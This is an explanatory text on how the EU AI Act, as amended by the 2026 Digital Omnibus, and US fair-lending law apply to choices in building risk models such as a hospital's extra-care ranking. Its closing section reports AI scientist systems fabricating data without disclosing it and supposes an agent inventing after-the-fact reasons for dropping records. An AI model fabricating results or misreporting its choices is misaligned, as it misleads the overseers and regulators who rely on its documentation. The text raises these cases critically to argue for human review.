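The heaviest duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. For most of these systems, the duties on data, documentation and human oversight were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date.

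| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus takes effect |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

In December 2026 these duties are law, but nobody has to comply with them yet. The Omnibus gives late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons for the delay. Only one of the missing standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly postponed the problem. The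 National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations not to treat the delay as a general pause.

A system already in use when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2030 even if their systems don't change. Replacing spending with a count of illnesses would presumably be a significant change, while retraining the same design on newer records may not be.

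The extra-care model would probably count as high-risk under the Act if a public health system in Europe used it, because Annex III covers systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare. A private hospital's model might not count as high-risk unless it is a medical device. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but it doesn't exempt those that profile people, and ranking patients by their predicted health is profiling.

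The main duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A hospital that asks an agent to build a model for its own use is the provider, even if none of its staff wrote any code. The provider must have a written agreement with companies that supply tools "used or integrated in" the system, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs. A hospital could use this requirement to demand the agent's trace, though a supplier might reply that an agent that only wrote the code is not part of the system. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from the requirement unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

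### What the data are supposed to measure

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current wording of each article. Article 10 covers training, validation and testing data. The provider's data practices must address the "relevant design choices", the origin of the data, and preparation such as labelling and cleaning. They must also address the provider's assumptions, in particular about what the data are "supposed to measure and represent".

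Article 10 comes close to requiring a definition of the construct. The extra-care hospital would have to write that its bills measure spending, and that it assumes spending represents need. Having to write down that assumption makes people more likely to question it. But a provider could clearly state a poor assumption, and Article 10 doesn't require the provider to test it against another target.

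The next duty is to examine the data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This should reveal the fault that the Obermeyer study found, provided that the hospital compares illness between groups as well as spending. The duty applies especially to systems whose outputs influence later inputs. The extra-care programme is one, because the nurses' calls prevent some admissions that would otherwise appear in the next model's training data.

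How much checking is enough remains unclear. Ceccon and colleagues call the policy on this vague and propose a first version of a "Data Bias Profile", which would report measurements of underrepresentation, label bias and proxies. The Act is most explicit about representation, which mattered less in their experiments than biased labels combined with proxies.

Article 10 also requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete. These aims can conflict, because deleting the patients with no HbA1c result leaves fewer gaps but removes most of the villagers. An agent told only to make the data "complete" might well delete those patients. The article also requires data to reflect the geographical setting in which people will use the system, which is a good argument for keeping the villagers.

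To check for bias by ethnicity, the hospital needs to know patients' ethnicity, which European data protection law treats as specially sensitive. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added and which already applies, allows a provider to use such data for finding and correcting bias if no other data would do. Two of its conditions matter for automated work:

- No other party may receive or access the data. Sending patients' ethnicity to a language model on another company's computers may break this condition.
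- The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the agreed storage period ends if that is sooner. An auditor who arrives later may be unable to repeat the comparison.

The Omnibus extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to those that build or use other AI systems, but it did not require them to look for bias.

### What goes in the technical file

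Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes into service and to keep it up to date. The contents are in an annex. The European Commission's *Annex IV* begins with the system's intended purpose, the provider's name and the version. The part that matters most for value judgments, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers:

- how the provider used tools from third parties
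- the key design choices, with the rationale and assumptions, including those about the people the system is for
- the main classification choices
- what the system is designed to optimise for, and how much its different parameters matter
- any trade-offs in the technical solutions that the provider adopted to comply with the Act

This resembles the decision record described earlier, but it doesn't expressly include rejected alternatives or the people who may lose. "We chose spending because the billing data have no gaps" is a rationale, though it mentions neither. The Act also doesn't require a named approver for each choice. Article 17 requires an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff, but a provider could meet that requirement with a general chart of job titles.

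Article 9 is stricter about the metric, requiring the provider to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. This is the closest the Act comes to preregistration, but the article sets no minimum time between defining them and testing. A team could try five metrics during development and choose its preferred one the day before the final test.

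The table matches the choices from the earlier sections to the closest legal provisions. The last column gives an interpretation of the text that no court has yet tested.

| Choice | Closest provision | Does it clearly reach the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Article 10 (assumptions), Annex IV (purpose) | Yes, the provider must state it |
| Target variable | Article 10 (assumptions), Annex IV (what the system optimises for) | Yes, but any target with a rationale may do |
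| Time horizon, cut-off, weights in a combined target | Annex IV (key design choices) | Only if the provider considers them "key" |
| Which patients and years to include | Article 10 (origin, representativeness) | Yes |
| Merging or dropping small groups | Article 10 (representativeness) | Partly: "sufficiently" has no number |
| Missing values | Article 10 (cleaning, data gaps) | Yes |
| Features | Article 10 (design choices), Annex IV (parameters) | Partly |
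| Protected attributes and proxy features | Articles 4a and 10 (bias) | Yes for testing, less clearly for prediction |
| Metric | Articles 9 and 15 | Yes: define it before testing and declare it to users |
| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Article 9 (acceptable risk) | No |
| Decision threshold | Article 9 (probabilistic thresholds) | Unclear: the phrase may only mean a pass mark for the test |
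| Groups to compare, and the fairness metric | Articles 10 and 13 | Partly for the groups, no for the metric |
| Accuracy given up for a smaller gap | Annex IV (trade-offs) | Only if the trade-off served to comply with the Act |
| Which of several nearly equal models to keep | None | No |

The two clearest gaps are how much weight to give each kind of error and which of several nearly equal models to use. Software usually makes both choices without user input. The provider could correctly describe the metric and the search in its file without mentioning that either choice affected anyone.

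Discrimination law can apply to some choices that the AI Act leaves open. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an employer whose model defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work, this target puts them at a disadvantage, even if they do the job better. But discrimination law would rarely protect people who are disadvantaged because they live in a village.

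The Act also does little to make providers keep a trace of an agent's development work. Article 12 requires a system to log events automatically over its lifetime, but the purposes it lists are spotting risks and monitoring the system in operation. An agent makes and discards its attempts before the system is in operation. Annex IV requires a description of the methods and steps of development, but a provider could write one without keeping the trace.

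### Oversight of the model in use

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

For the extra-care programme, this means that a nurse could see why a patient ranks low and enrol that patient anyway, but nobody would have to watch the agent build the model or approve its definition of need. Doctors in the Obermeyer study could also change the list, yet they corrected little of the disparity. A nurse who reviews the top 1,500 names won't see a villager whom the code removed before scoring. For oversight to be effective, the hospital would have to show its nurses who is missing from the list and tell them what the score predicts.

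### Credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. Scoring systems may still use age within limits. Sharma describes two legal theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means using a protected attribute, or a proxy for one, to make decisions. Disparate impact means that an apparently neutral process produces unequal results for different groups.

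The first theory mainly constrains which features a model can use. Sharma cites a study by Black and others, who found that lenders look for proxies using judgment and improvised statistics. Some keep "green and yellow and red lists" of variables. The study also records a complaint that regulators provide no concrete metrics. Convention partly fills the gap. For example, the industry has come to accept credit scores as features, although they clearly differ between demographic groups. The length of a person's credit history is a harder case, because it helps to predict repayment but may also reveal age. Sharma suggests that a lender could cap the value, for instance by recording every history longer than ten years as ten.

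A rejected applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons, or to a notice explaining how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements the 1974 Act, the lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, but they don't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of credit history" can be enough. The applicant learns about a feature, but not what the model predicted, which errors the lender weighted more heavily or whether an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

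To look for disparate impact, lenders calculate an adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. If a lender approves 40% of Black applicants and 50% of White applicants, the ratio is 0.8. Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race, so they often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Sharma explains that these estimates pull each group's apparent share towards its average, so a proxy, meaning a feature that reveals race, can seem to pass the test. Sharma proposes lowering the threshold for flagging a feature.

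The search for a less discriminatory alternative belongs to this second theory, disparate impact, and federal support for the theory has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop disparate impact as far as the law allows. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove it from Regulation B. Older guides to fair lending are therefore unreliable on this point, and a lender needs to check the regulation's current text. Neither step changes the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act includes disparate impact.

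States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, and that one feature, the average default rate at an applicant's college, disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. It also objected that Earnest had trained a model on discretionary human decisions, which is a complaint about the target variable. A lender operating in several states therefore has good reason to keep searching for fairer models and record what it finds, whatever federal agencies do.

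### Whether the tool can write the file

An agent that has just built a model can also write documentation that fills in every heading in Annex IV. The case for accepting that documentation is fairly strong. Article 11 requires the file to demonstrate compliance and give the authorities clear and complete information, but it doesn't specify who must write it. The agent can list every transformation from its own trace. The European Union also encourages simpler paperwork. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must create a short documentation form for smaller firms, and its AI Office must prepare a questionnaire, including through an automated tool, for organisations required to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights.

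One objection is that the file may be false. Luo and colleagues found AI scientist systems that made up data and did not always say so in their papers. The provider remains responsible for such a file, because it must be able to demonstrate compliance when an authority asks. Another objection is that the rationale may be invented after the decision, as when an agent drops incomplete records out of habit and later explains that this "improves data quality".

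Accurate documentation can show that a model is unacceptable. Suppose the agent writes that it chose spending as the measure of need because the billing records had no gaps, and that it did not check whether spending represents need equally well for all groups. The hospital would have met part of Article 11 by documenting this, but the document would show that it breached Article 10 by failing to examine the data for bias.

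Annex IV also requires test reports that the responsible persons have dated and signed. Signing makes a person answerable for the tests, though it doesn't prove that anyone thought about the choices. The Act's articles neither approve nor forbid documents written by AI. The Act directs the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and those guidelines are the natural place to look for an official answer on this.

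The safest reading of the law is that a tool may draft the file, but people must supply or adopt the reasons for choices that involve value judgments. Software can fill in the versions, row counts and test results, and a second program can check them against the trace. The programme director should write the entry on what the model will predict and why before the agent starts. If the agent made the choice first, the file should record this and separate the agent's reason for the choice from the director's reason for keeping it.

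The same caution applies to letters for rejected loan applicants. A language model can turn an applicant's data into a fluent explanation, but Regulation B requires the letter to state the factors that the lender actually considered. If the letter gives a short credit history as the reason when the score depended mainly on the applicant's college, the lender has broken the rule, even if the letter sounds reasonable. The lender should take the reasons from the scoring model itself and use the language model only to put them into plain words.
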